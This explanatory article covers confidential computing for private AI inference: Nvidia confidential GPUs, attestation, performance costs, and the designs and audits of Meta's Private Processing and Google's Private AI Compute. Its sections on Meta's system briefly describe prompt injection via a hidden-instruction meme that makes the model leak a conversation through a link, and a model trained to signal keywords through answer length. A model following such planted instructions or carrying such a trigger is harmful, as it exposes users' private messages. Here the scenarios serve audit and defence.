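# Confidential computing for private AI inference: the Nvidia, Meta, Google and Anthropic designs

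## How trusted execution environments and Nvidia's confidential GPUs protect data in use

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the text normally goes to a company's server, and anyone with enough control over that server can read both the question and the answer. Confidential computing lets software run on a computer without the computer's operator being able to see inside the running program. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it, and signs a statement of which software it has loaded there. In 2023 Nvidia brought the technique to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Several companies have since used confidential computing to offer private inference, where inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output.

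Meta announced Private Processing for its messaging app WhatsApp in April 2025. In June, the AI developer Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published design principles for private AI inference systems. Google followed in November with Private AI Compute, which lets phones send heavier AI tasks to its data centres. Each design reduces the number of people a user has to trust, but users must still trust someone, and who that is differs between designs.

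### Why the model needs readable data

Encryption already protects data crossing a network or stored on a disk. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) identifies data in use as the remaining gap. A language model turns a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) points out that this arithmetic needs direct access to the inputs, outputs and weights, so the server has to hold all three in readable form at some point.

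Two cryptographic methods can avoid this problem. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the user can open. Multi-party computation splits the work among several independent providers, each of which handles scrambled data that only a large group of them could recover together. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review that Google commissioned from the security consultancy NCC Group, explain that both methods can handle small jobs such as generating a digital signature but are impractical for AI, because a modern inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

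*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open-source system for confidential inference, cites a speed of about 0.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for THOR, a homomorphic encryption method running on a GPU. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. Anderson and colleagues conclude that for the foreseeable future practical inference must run on unencrypted data, and that users must therefore trust the hardware maker. Confidential computing accepts this and tries to remove the need to trust anyone else.

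### Isolation, measurement and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory and code the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The most relevant kind here is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains, each CVM gets its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back. The hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines, can ordinarily read all of their memory, but with a CVM it can read only ciphertext.

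A user on the other side of the internet still has no way of knowing whether the server really works like this. Attestation supplies the evidence. Suppose a phone wants a server to summarise a private conversation:

1. As the CVM starts, the processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads, say 7f3a. This is the measurement, and changing a single byte of the software would change it.
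2. The software inside the CVM creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in encrypted memory and passes the public key to the processor.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the public key into one report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The phone checks the signature, then looks for 7f3a on its list of approved software. If it finds a match, it encrypts the conversation with a fresh key and releases that key, locked so that only the CVM's private key can open it.

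If an administrator had added a line of code that copies each conversation to a disk, the measurement would have been different, perhaps c91e, and the phone would not have sent its key.

Attestation establishes which software is running, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it deserves the user's trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that users can verify how the attested software treats their data if they can audit it, but otherwise have to trust both the model's owner and the company that runs the servers.

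Apple set the precedent for consumer AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which extends the privacy protections of Apple's devices to servers built on Apple chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged access while the system runs, non-targetability (an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system) and verifiable transparency. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it, so the chain of trust ends with the operator it was meant to constrain. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple now requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised.

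### How the H100 joins the protected area

A CVM protects the main processor and its memory, but nearly all of a large model's computation runs on GPUs. These connect to the processor over a link called PCIe, which an attacker who controls the machine can tap. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The mode relies on a CVM from AMD or Intel and extends that CVM's protected area to include the GPU.

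The sequence begins with a setting in the GPU's permanent memory that takes effect at the next reset. When the GPU starts, a small security processor inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and blocks anything unsigned from running. The GPU also measures its firmware and selected settings during startup, much as the CVM's processor measured the software in the phone example.

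Next, the GPU uses a firewall to block the host from the protected part of its memory and hide 99.78% of its control registers, through which a host normally operates a GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode also disables debugging tools such as JTAG, a standard port for testing electronics. It restricts the baseboard management controller too, a second small computer on the server's motherboard that gives technicians remote control over nearly everything in the machine. In confidential mode, this controller can read little beyond the card's health. Performance counters are also disabled, because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is computing.

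The Nvidia driver inside the CVM and the GPU's firmware then agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone listening in. They derive the keys for the different kinds of traffic from this secret.

The GPU must pass an attestation check before it will accept programs. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture, and a key derived from it signs a report of the GPU's measurements. A verifier compares these measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for its firmware and drivers, and checks that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificate. Customers can run the verifier inside the CVM or use Nvidia's online service. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), so it adds no delay to individual requests.

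From here on, a prompt reaches the GPU through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that anyone on the host can read. The CVM encrypts the prompt and places the ciphertext there, and the GPU copies it into protected memory and decrypts it. Every message carries an authentication tag that reveals tampering. The CVM and GPU also count messages, so if an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the result is an error. The keys disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

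Outsiders can check only part of this system. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to reconstruct it and found much of it closed, so they had to intercept traffic between components and compare it with Nvidia's patents. They still could not determine which of two security processors inside the GPU carries out attestation, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They note that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But it shows how customers must also rely on Nvidia's account of what much of the firmware does, even though they can confirm that the GPU is running Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia's public claim that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data is too strong because, as Anderson and colleagues observe, a chip's designer can always build in a hidden way to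 extract data.

### What stays unencrypted, and what newer chips change

Data in the H100's memory is unencrypted because the chip has to compute on it and encryption would slow the memory down. A firewall blocks the host from the protected region, so an attacker would have to open the package containing the processor and memory and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues say this would be difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model covers basic physical attacks, such as a device that taps the PCIe connection, but not sophisticated ones.

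The other exception is NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Large models often need several GPUs at once, and on eight-GPU Hopper servers the traffic over NVLink stays in plaintext. Nvidia says it removed the encryption to improve performance. The compromise is easier to defend because this mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single CVM, so no other customer shares the links. Someone who tapped the links inside the server could still read intermediate results of the computation. Leaving NVLink unencrypted therefore adds little risk from remote administrators and other tenants, but more from people who physically handle the server.

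Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one CVM. It also supports TDISP, a newer standard that lets the GPU exchange encrypted data with the CVM directly, without bounce buffers. TDISP requires a compatible main processor, firmware and driver. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, treated it as a future improvement because support was not yet shipping for their system. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran several isolated multi-GPU CVMs at once on a Blackwell server but reported a remaining gap in the attestation of the switches that connect the GPUs. Rubin, Nvidia's third confidential generation, extends the protected area from one server to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

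### What the protection costs

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic itself. On Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted, so the chip computes on it as usual. The overhead comes from moving data between the CVM and the GPU, because everything must be encrypted at one end and decrypted at the other.

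Confidential mode greatly slows bulk transfers to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the firm Confidential.ai, measured a drop from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second when copying from the main processor to a B200. At those speeds, a model with 16 gigabytes of weights would take about 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. This barely matters for a chatbot, since the weights load once and a prompt is tiny by comparison, but a service that keeps swapping models in and out is delayed at every swap. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested that case on one H100 and found throughput 45–70% higher with confidential mode off.

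Small commands also add delay, though less obviously. To produce each token, the main processor sends the GPU a stream of instructions to start calculations, and each one passes through the encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid timed a single submission at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode.

Their test of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, shows how this adds up. They ran it on one B200 with eight requests in progress, using the popular serving program vLLM, which issues about 185 submissions for each step of text generation. A step yields one token for each of the eight requests. Without protection it took 4.51 milliseconds, which gives 1,772 tokens a second. The extra cost should be 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or 2.27 milliseconds, making a step of 6.78 milliseconds and a rate of 1,180 tokens a second. The measured rate was 1,179. A third of the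 throughput had gone, while the encryption work itself took only 0.5% of processor time. (Asad and Grunseid also run the sum backwards from the measured gap to arrive at 185 submissions, so the match is better read as a consistency check than as a blind forecast.)

Operators can avoid most of this loss. Larger batches of requests make each step longer but leave the extra 2.27 milliseconds unchanged, so Asad and Grunseid expect the penalty to shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes of a real service. Operators can also record the whole sequence of commands in advance and submit it all at once, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

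Differences in software and workload like these help explain why published figures vary so much. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the standard early benchmark, is largely the work of Phala Network, a confidential-computing company. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a rented Google Cloud machine for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. They state the gap between normal and confidential speeds as a percentage of the slower, confidential speed, which gives 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models. The table gives every result as the share of normal throughput lost.

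| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | one H100 | Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | one H100 | Phi-3 14B, one request at a time | 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
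| Yin and Wang | Blackwell | language-model serving | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | the same | about 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% |
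| Nvidia | B300 server | the same, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |

The low Blackwell figures come from tuned software. Asad and Grunseid traced the 38.9% loss to the serving program, which waits for each token to be copied back to the main processor before it starts the next step. A patch that moves this copying into the background cut the single-GPU penalty to below 1% in most of their tests, though on a different model. Nvidia's runs used similar patches, and its advertised 98% of normal speed is near the favourable end of its own results.

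Zhu and colleagues also report almost no performance loss for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100, but in their compressed set-up the model produced only 2.5 tokens a second. When each token takes 400 milliseconds, a few milliseconds of overhead make little difference. The result is therefore little evidence of how a well-tuned service would perform, though it has encouraged the idea that the protection doesn't slow large models. Wang and colleagues found that the larger of their two models lost more performance. They did no detailed profiling, so it is still unclear why the two H100 studies differ.

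Encrypting NVLink traffic between Blackwell GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid put it at 10–18% of the connection's bandwidth. A service's actual loss depends on how much data the GPUs exchange, which is greatest while they process the prompt. In the eight-GPU test, the loss rose to 14.4% when answers were shortened from 2,048 tokens to 256. The effect of prompt length depends on how the operator divides the model. In a configuration that splits the attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) across GPUs, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model that kept those layers whole on each GPU, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

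Individual users will rarely notice the slowdown. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the wait for the first token from the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 24 to 29 milliseconds. Operators will notice it because a confidential server reaches its capacity sooner. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B in confidential mode leveled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress, while the unprotected version reached 1.01 with 40. They advise operators of similar single-GPU services to plan for 15–25% more capacity at first, then measure with real traffic.

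## Meta's Private Processing and what its auditors found

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. Phones are often not powerful enough to run a model that can summarise them. Private Processing is meant to let Meta run such a model on its own servers without seeing the messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper whose third version appeared on 20 October 2026, says that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

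Meta also says that if someone tries to cheat, either the phone should send no data or the attempt should become publicly discoverable. Discovery is the weaker protection, because it may come after messages have leaked. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) call this standard "eventual transparency" in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. Under this standard, malicious code may run for a time, provided that someone is likely to find it eventually.

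Meta counts its own insiders among the possible attackers, along with suppliers and malicious users. It doesn't try to defend against an insider who colludes with AMD or Nvidia.

### A summary request from phone to model and back

When a user asked for a summary of unread messages in a group chat, the app sent the messages in order, each sender's display name, a random request number and the phone's locale, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's audit of the service (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). The version NCC Group examined left out photos, videos and messages that had already disappeared.

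The phone first has to show that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It uses an anonymous credential, a token that Meta's server approves without seeing it. In a simplified example with ordinary numbers, the server's secret number is 5, and the public numbers are 2 and 10 (5 × 2).

1. The phone makes up a random token and converts it to a number, 7. It also picks a random mask, 3, and sends the server 7 + 3 × 2 = 13.
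2. The server checks the user's account, multiplies 13 by its secret and returns 65.
3. The phone removes the mask by subtracting 3 × 10, which leaves 35. This is 5 × 7, the token multiplied by a secret that the phone never learned.
4. Later, the phone anonymously presents the token with a fingerprint calculated from the token and 35. The server works out 5 × 7 for itself, gets the same fingerprint and accepts.

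The server received only 13 when it approved the token, so it can't connect the 7 to an account. In this example, anyone could find the secret by dividing 10 by 2, but the real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do the division. Meta limits how many tokens each user can obtain and how often each token works, which prevents anonymous users from flooding the service.

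The phone's network address could still identify the user, so the request goes through an oblivious relay, a third-party server that hides the address from Meta. The internet infrastructure company Fastly runs the relay. The phone encrypts its request for Meta's gateway and sends it to Fastly, which can see the address but not the contents. Fastly removes the address and forwards the request. The gateway decrypts the outer layer, checks the token and picks a CVM based on region and load. It can't decrypt the inner layer, which is an encrypted session between the phone and the CVM.

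Before sending any messages, the phone checks the CVM by sending it a random number. The CVM returns an AMD-signed attestation containing that number. It also returns a signed statement from Cloudflare, another internet infrastructure company, that the software's measurement is in Cloudflare's transparency log, a published record of software fingerprints. The app carries AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key, so it can check both signatures itself. It disconnects if either signature fails, if the processor's firmware is too old, if the log entry has expired or if Meta has revoked the software. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours.

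The conversation leaves the phone only at this point and goes to the orchestrator, a CVM that coordinates the work. The orchestrator checks the attestation of a second CVM, which has an H100 attached, and forwards the messages to it over another encrypted connection. In the version that Bakos Lang and colleagues examined, Meta's openly available Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the summary and another model checked it. The summary returns to the phone encrypted. The CVMs don't write the messages to storage, and they discard the model's intermediate calculations when the request ends. For a longer exchange with the AI, the phone keeps the history and sends it again with every question.

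Anonymous routing limits the damage if someone breaks into a server. An insider who controlled one server in a thousand would see roughly one request in a thousand, but could not steer a particular person's messages there. Apple also requires this property, which it calls non-targetability. The protection fails if Fastly and Meta pool their records. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately rely on both firms wanting to protect their reputations.

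Users also have to trust the app, which performs all the checks on the phone. Meta writes the app and does not publish its source code, although researchers can reverse-engineer the compiled version.

### What researchers can inspect

Meta sorts the components it logs into auditable and private ones. Eligible researchers can obtain the program binaries, revocation lists and identities of authorised servers. Meta withholds the model weights and system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text). It says the private components contain no executable code. Both audits describe plans to show the private components to outside reviewers under non-disclosure agreements, but the 2026 white paper says Meta maintains them internally.

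Cloudflare also logs fingerprints of the private components, so outsiders can see that Meta has changed the model, but not how the new one behaves. For example, Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could train a model to write unusually long answers whenever a conversation contains certain keywords. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length, so the engineers could spot those conversations by watching network traffic. Meta left the issue open, replying that such an attack would be sophisticated and would reveal little about users the attacker couldn't identify.

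Cloudflare's log is also simpler than many transparency logs, which use a Merkle tree to link all their entries mathematically so that nobody can rewrite an old one unnoticed. Cloudflare's is a series of separately signed and timestamped entries. Hess and colleagues explain that Cloudflare could show one researcher a certain fingerprint for entry 500 and later show another researcher a different one. The researchers would have to compare every entry to notice.

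Trail of Bits classed this as informational because it would help an attacker only if Cloudflare colluded with Meta. NCC Group objected to Meta's documents using the term "inclusion proofs", which normally implies the stronger kind of log. The 2026 white paper states in a footnote that the log does not use a Merkle tree, but its table of threats still uses the term "inclusion proof".

Meta can also withhold a binary from researchers, typically for up to 90 days, if the release contains a security fix that a supplier has asked it to keep confidential. During that time, the software is already handling messages. WhatsApp users can turn on a report, off by default, that records what the app sent and which attestations it received.

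### Direct connections and web search

The white paper describes two exceptions to the path above. In the first, the phone still goes through Fastly's relay while the gateway chooses a CVM, but later requests for some features travel directly over Meta's network to that CVM. Meta does not name these features. The contents stay encrypted, but Meta may see the user's network address.

When Meta announced the system in April 2025, it said it would not know which user was connecting to which CVM. If a request is sent directly, Meta may be able to work that out from the user's address. Meta says it preserves non-targetability by choosing connections at random from a pool of a minimum size and strictly limiting retries. Without a retry limit, an insider could keep breaking a user's connection until it landed on a compromised server. These measures make it hard to choose a user's server in advance,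 but they don't hide that someone at that address is using the service.

Web search is a larger exception because text leaves the TEE unencrypted. If a question needs current information, the model writes search queries based on the prompt and the relevant conversation. It sends them to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass them to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five 100-character queries. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries. It instructs the model to include as little as possible in them and shows the user every query. Users can also turn search off.

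A search query of a hundred characters can still reveal a good deal, and "Divorce lawyer Leeds joint mortgage one income" takes fewer than 50. The promise that messages never become available to Meta therefore does not cover whatever the model copies into a search.

Search also weakens one of Meta's arguments about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. In its white paper's threat table, Meta says prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else. But the paper also gives prompt injection as a reason for the limit of five queries. A successful injection could try to put private details into those queries, and the limit would reduce how much got out.

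Meta extended Private Processing to Incognito Chat, a private AI chat feature, in May 2026 and to its AI glasses in September. The white paper doesn't mention either product, but it describes support for continuing conversations and real-time media. The two published audits don't cover Incognito Chat or the glasses because they examined the message summary service in 2025.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group did not consider prompt injection a serious risk, partly because the model could only read text and had no access to sensitive functions. They warned that if Meta later let the model read images, an attacker could hide instructions in a harmless-looking meme and get a user to share it. Those instructions could make the model insert a link that leaked the conversation.

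### The two audits

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its audit in the first half of 2025. Specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mostly read source code and did some testing on development systems. They made 21 findings and rated the three most notable as medium risk. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one for planned development.

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks auditing Private Processing in February 2025. They spent two of those weeks on its design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. Hess and colleagues report 28 findings, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight open. The open findings were all low severity or informational.

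The two lists overlap, so there are fewer than 49 separate flaws. The firms rated some of the same problems differently. Both found that phones would accept old software whose log entry should have expired, but NCC Group rated this medium severity and Trail of Bits rated it informational. Meta paid for both audits and gave the auditors access to its source code. Neither team reviewed the internal systems of Fastly or Cloudflare, or the firmware of AMD and Nvidia.

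### What went wrong, and how Meta fixed it

Some of the most serious flaws came from data that the CVM loaded after the processor took its measurement. In one case, the CVM read a settings file from a disk supplied by the host machine. An insider could add a line that made a program load extra code, which could then copy every message into a log. This would not have changed the measured software, so the phone in the earlier example would still have received 7f3a and sent the conversation. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts each value to 50 simple characters.

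The host also supplied tables describing the machine's hardware, and these can contain small programs that run during start-up. The auditors used one such program to write a value into the CVM's memory. Meta responded by adding the fingerprint of the expected tables to the measurement.

Another flaw was in how the phone checked for outdated processor firmware, which it is supposed to reject. It took the security patch level from a report that the firmware itself fills in, so compromised firmware at level 1 could report level 9. AMD's certificate is more reliable because the processor derives a different signing key for each patch level, and old firmware can't obtain the key for a newer one. The app now compares the patch levels in the report and the certificate, and disconnects if they differ.

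Attestations could also be reused. The original design did not include a random number from the phone, so nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it and tamper with its memory to extract the private key. They could then use the key and its attestation on Meta's network to pose as a real CVM indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting the phone's random number into every attestation, so a saved copy no longer matches a new connection.

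Two weaknesses in the anonymous routing could have let Meta single out individual users. Meta gave phones the public key for its gateway, so it could have given one person a unique key and recognised every request that used it. Fastly now distributes the keys, which makes it harder for Meta to give one user a different key. The token server could also have marked someone by returning a wrong answer. In the example above, if it sent 66 instead of 65, the phone would end up with 36, and the token would fail when the phone presented it. Meta would then know whose request it was. The server now has to prove that it used the correct secret, and the phone discards the token if the proof fails.

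Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that these were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in the TEE model, and that other companies are likely to repeat them. The flaws above fit that conclusion, since Meta could fix each one by changing its own software or procedures. The audit offers less evidence about the chips, because the team did not review the chips' firmware or attempt physical attacks.

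Trail of Bits also says Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

One of them is that phones would trust a suitable AMD processor anywhere, whether or not Meta owned it. Signing keys extracted from compromised AMD chips are available online, and an insider could use one to impersonate a CVM. Meta now lists its authorised processors in Cloudflare's log. Researchers can check the list for keys known to have leaked, but they can't confirm that each processor is in a Meta data centre.

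The other affects Meta's promise that cheating will be discoverable. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer altering the bootloader, the program that starts the CVM, so that it checks only the first four bytes of a 32-byte fingerprint. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a computer to find a matching malicious file by trial and error. The altered bootloader's fingerprint would appear in the public log, but the bootloader would pass normal tests, and the auditors thought even Meta's own security engineers would be highly unlikely to notice the change.

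Meta has since introduced automatic builds from recorded source code, which make it harder for one engineer to insert such a change unnoticed. But when the audit ended, outsiders could not rebuild the complete software from public source code and compare the result with what Meta runs, so they would have to find the change in the compiled binaries.

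## Google's Private AI Compute and the Anthropic and Pattern Labs report: two answers on whom to trust

A WhatsApp user's phone checks AMD's signature and Cloudflare's log entry before it sends Meta any messages. With Private AI Compute, Google checks its own servers on the phone's behalf. Google told users in its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, that no one else could access their data, "not even Google". The design protects users from individual Google employees, but they still have to trust Google as a company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead assume that the user, the model's owner and the company running the servers all distrust one another.

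### From the phone to the TPU

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs itself. Suppose a phone wants a summary of a private email:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, using a blinding method much like WhatsApp's. It then connects through an oblivious relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly.
2. It opens an encrypted session with a frontend server, which runs in a CVM on an AMD processor.
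3. The frontend passes the email to an orchestration server, also in a TEE, which picks a TPU machine.
4. Gemini writes the summary on the TPU machine, and the answer returns to the phone through the orchestration server and a set of filters.

In step 2 the phone must verify that the frontend is genuine. Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed the system for NCC Group, explain that the phone's software contains a public key for the frontend, but the matching private key stays in Keystore, a separate Google service that holds keys and uses them for other programs. Keystore decrypts for the frontend only if the frontend presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues that token after checking the frontend's attestation. The servers later in the chain also use Borg Prime's tokens to identify one another.

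The phone therefore learns only that the server can use the right key. It has to take Borg Prime's word for the attestation.

Users also rely on Google for the TPU's security. In its technical brief of November 2025, Google says the TPU platform has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google's Titan security chip anchors the attestation of the machine's software, and administrators can't open a command line on a running machine. But only Google vouches for the TPU, whereas the frontend runs on a processor that AMD vouches for.

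Google could read requests by altering the frontend to send a copy of each one elsewhere, then having Borg Prime issue a token for the altered version. The phone would still receive the key it expected and would continue as normal. Anderson and colleagues note that users' only remaining protection would be the relay, which makes it hard to pick out one person's requests.

### The case for trusting Google

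Google's design aims to stop a rogue administrator from obtaining private data, even if that person controls the hypervisors on any number of servers. An attacker would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware to get data out. Google manages each under separate procedures meant to stop any employee from subverting it alone. Google's brief also rules out the emergency access that companies often keep for repairing a broken service.

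The best argument for a design that trusts Google is that removing this trust would gain little. Practical inference needs readable data, and Google designs the chips that process it, so Google could always build in a hidden way for data to leave a TPU. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's ultimate power over the data is "logically unavoidable". On this view, Borg Prime adds no new party to trust, and it lets Google use security procedures it has refined for its own network.

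But building a hidden exit into a chip would be much harder for Google than producing a false token. Google would have to design the exit, manufacture the chip and install it across its data centres, whereas a false token needs only software changes and the cooperation of the people who control Borg Prime. An independent check of the attestation would make a false token harder to hide, though Google would still control its chips.

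The difference matters most when the company as a whole comes under pressure. Anderson and colleagues considered how Google and a relay company might combine their records to identify users, and thought a court order was the most likely way this would happen. Internal controls against rogue employees offer little protection if management has to comply with such an order.

### What NCC Group examined

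Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project between April and September 2025, including 15 on writing the public summary. They spent 21 days on the architecture, 20 on the encrypted sessions and attestation, and 44 on components such as the relay and the transparency log. Google excluded the AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps from the scope. The architecture review covered the TPU platform, but the more detailed work did not cover the TPU hardware.

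The consultants made 11 findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium findings could let an attacker overload a program by sending it too much data. The third concerned privacy. If only one phone asks for a token at 3:14 a.m. and a request reaches the inference servers two seconds later, an insider who can see both sets of timestamps can guess whose request it was, because the token server knows which device asked. Unusually large uploads could similarly give someone away.

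Anderson and colleagues considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a lone insider might exploit it with little chance of detection, although they thought doing so would be technically difficult. Google replied that the number of people using the service at once makes such matching hard, though that helps less at quiet times. The public summary lists all 11 findings as "reported", whereas Meta's auditors recorded which flaws Meta had fixed.

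Some of the evidence came from Google's own demonstrations. Crashed programs often save a copy of their memory, which could contain a user's email. The consultants lacked permission to test this themselves, so they watched on a shared screen as Google crashed three programs and showed that none saved a copy. They could not feasibly confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.

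They concluded overall that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. This supports Google's claims about insiders much better than its claim that "not even Google" can access the data.

### What Google has opened to outsiders

At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to inspect the programs themselves, so only Google and people it had approved could tell whether the service was compromised. The consultants were also unsure whether the ledger covered all the settings files that affect security. Any omission would matter, because Meta's auditors had found that an unmeasured settings file could load malicious code.

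Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phone and server. They could then confirm that the evidence listed only programs that Google had approved for the service and third parties could inspect. Google also promised further audits, more access to code and binaries, and rewards for researchers who find flaws.

By December 2026 Google had delivered part of this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google had published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of an independent audit. Google also invited privacy specialists to review its verification protocols. Pogorelec writes that devices "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, so it's unclear whether they already do. She doesn't say whether experts can inspect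 the attestations from live sessions.

Apple's arrangement with Google suggests that Google's data centres can support more outside checking. When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to those data centres, it promised to publish every binary and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack (the software underneath the virtual machines) so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple's version uses Nvidia GPUs, so Google could not copy it to TPUs unchanged.

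Private AI Compute originally erased everything when a task ended. In *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), Google announced plans for a lasting memory that would work across a user's devices. It would encrypt each person's store with keys held only on their devices, and a TEE would briefly unlock the data to answer a request. The keys would protect the stored data, but a compromised TEE could expose months of accumulated context instead of a single email.

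In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which AMD and Google call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the AMD processor's protected area extends to the TPUs after their identities and security settings are checked. TechRadar also found that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to its confidential VMs, and that key security details remained unpublished. The article does not link the 8tx to Private AI Compute.

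Some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. A company that puts its model there needs to keep its own weights secret, because someone else controls the machine that holds them.

### Three parties who distrust one another

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, wrote their 2025 report for situations such as a hospital sending patient records to an AI lab's model on a cloud company's servers. The hospital doesn't want the lab or the cloud company to read the records, and the lab doesn't want either of the others to copy the model's weights. The cloud company wants to assure both that it can't see the records or the weights.

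The report treats each party as a possible attacker against the others. It also assumes an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

A system can protect the records or the weights without protecting both. If the cloud company decrypts the hospital's request and forwards it to the TEE, the weights may be safe, but the cloud company can read the records. To prevent this, the hospital must encrypt the records so that only the TEE can decrypt them.

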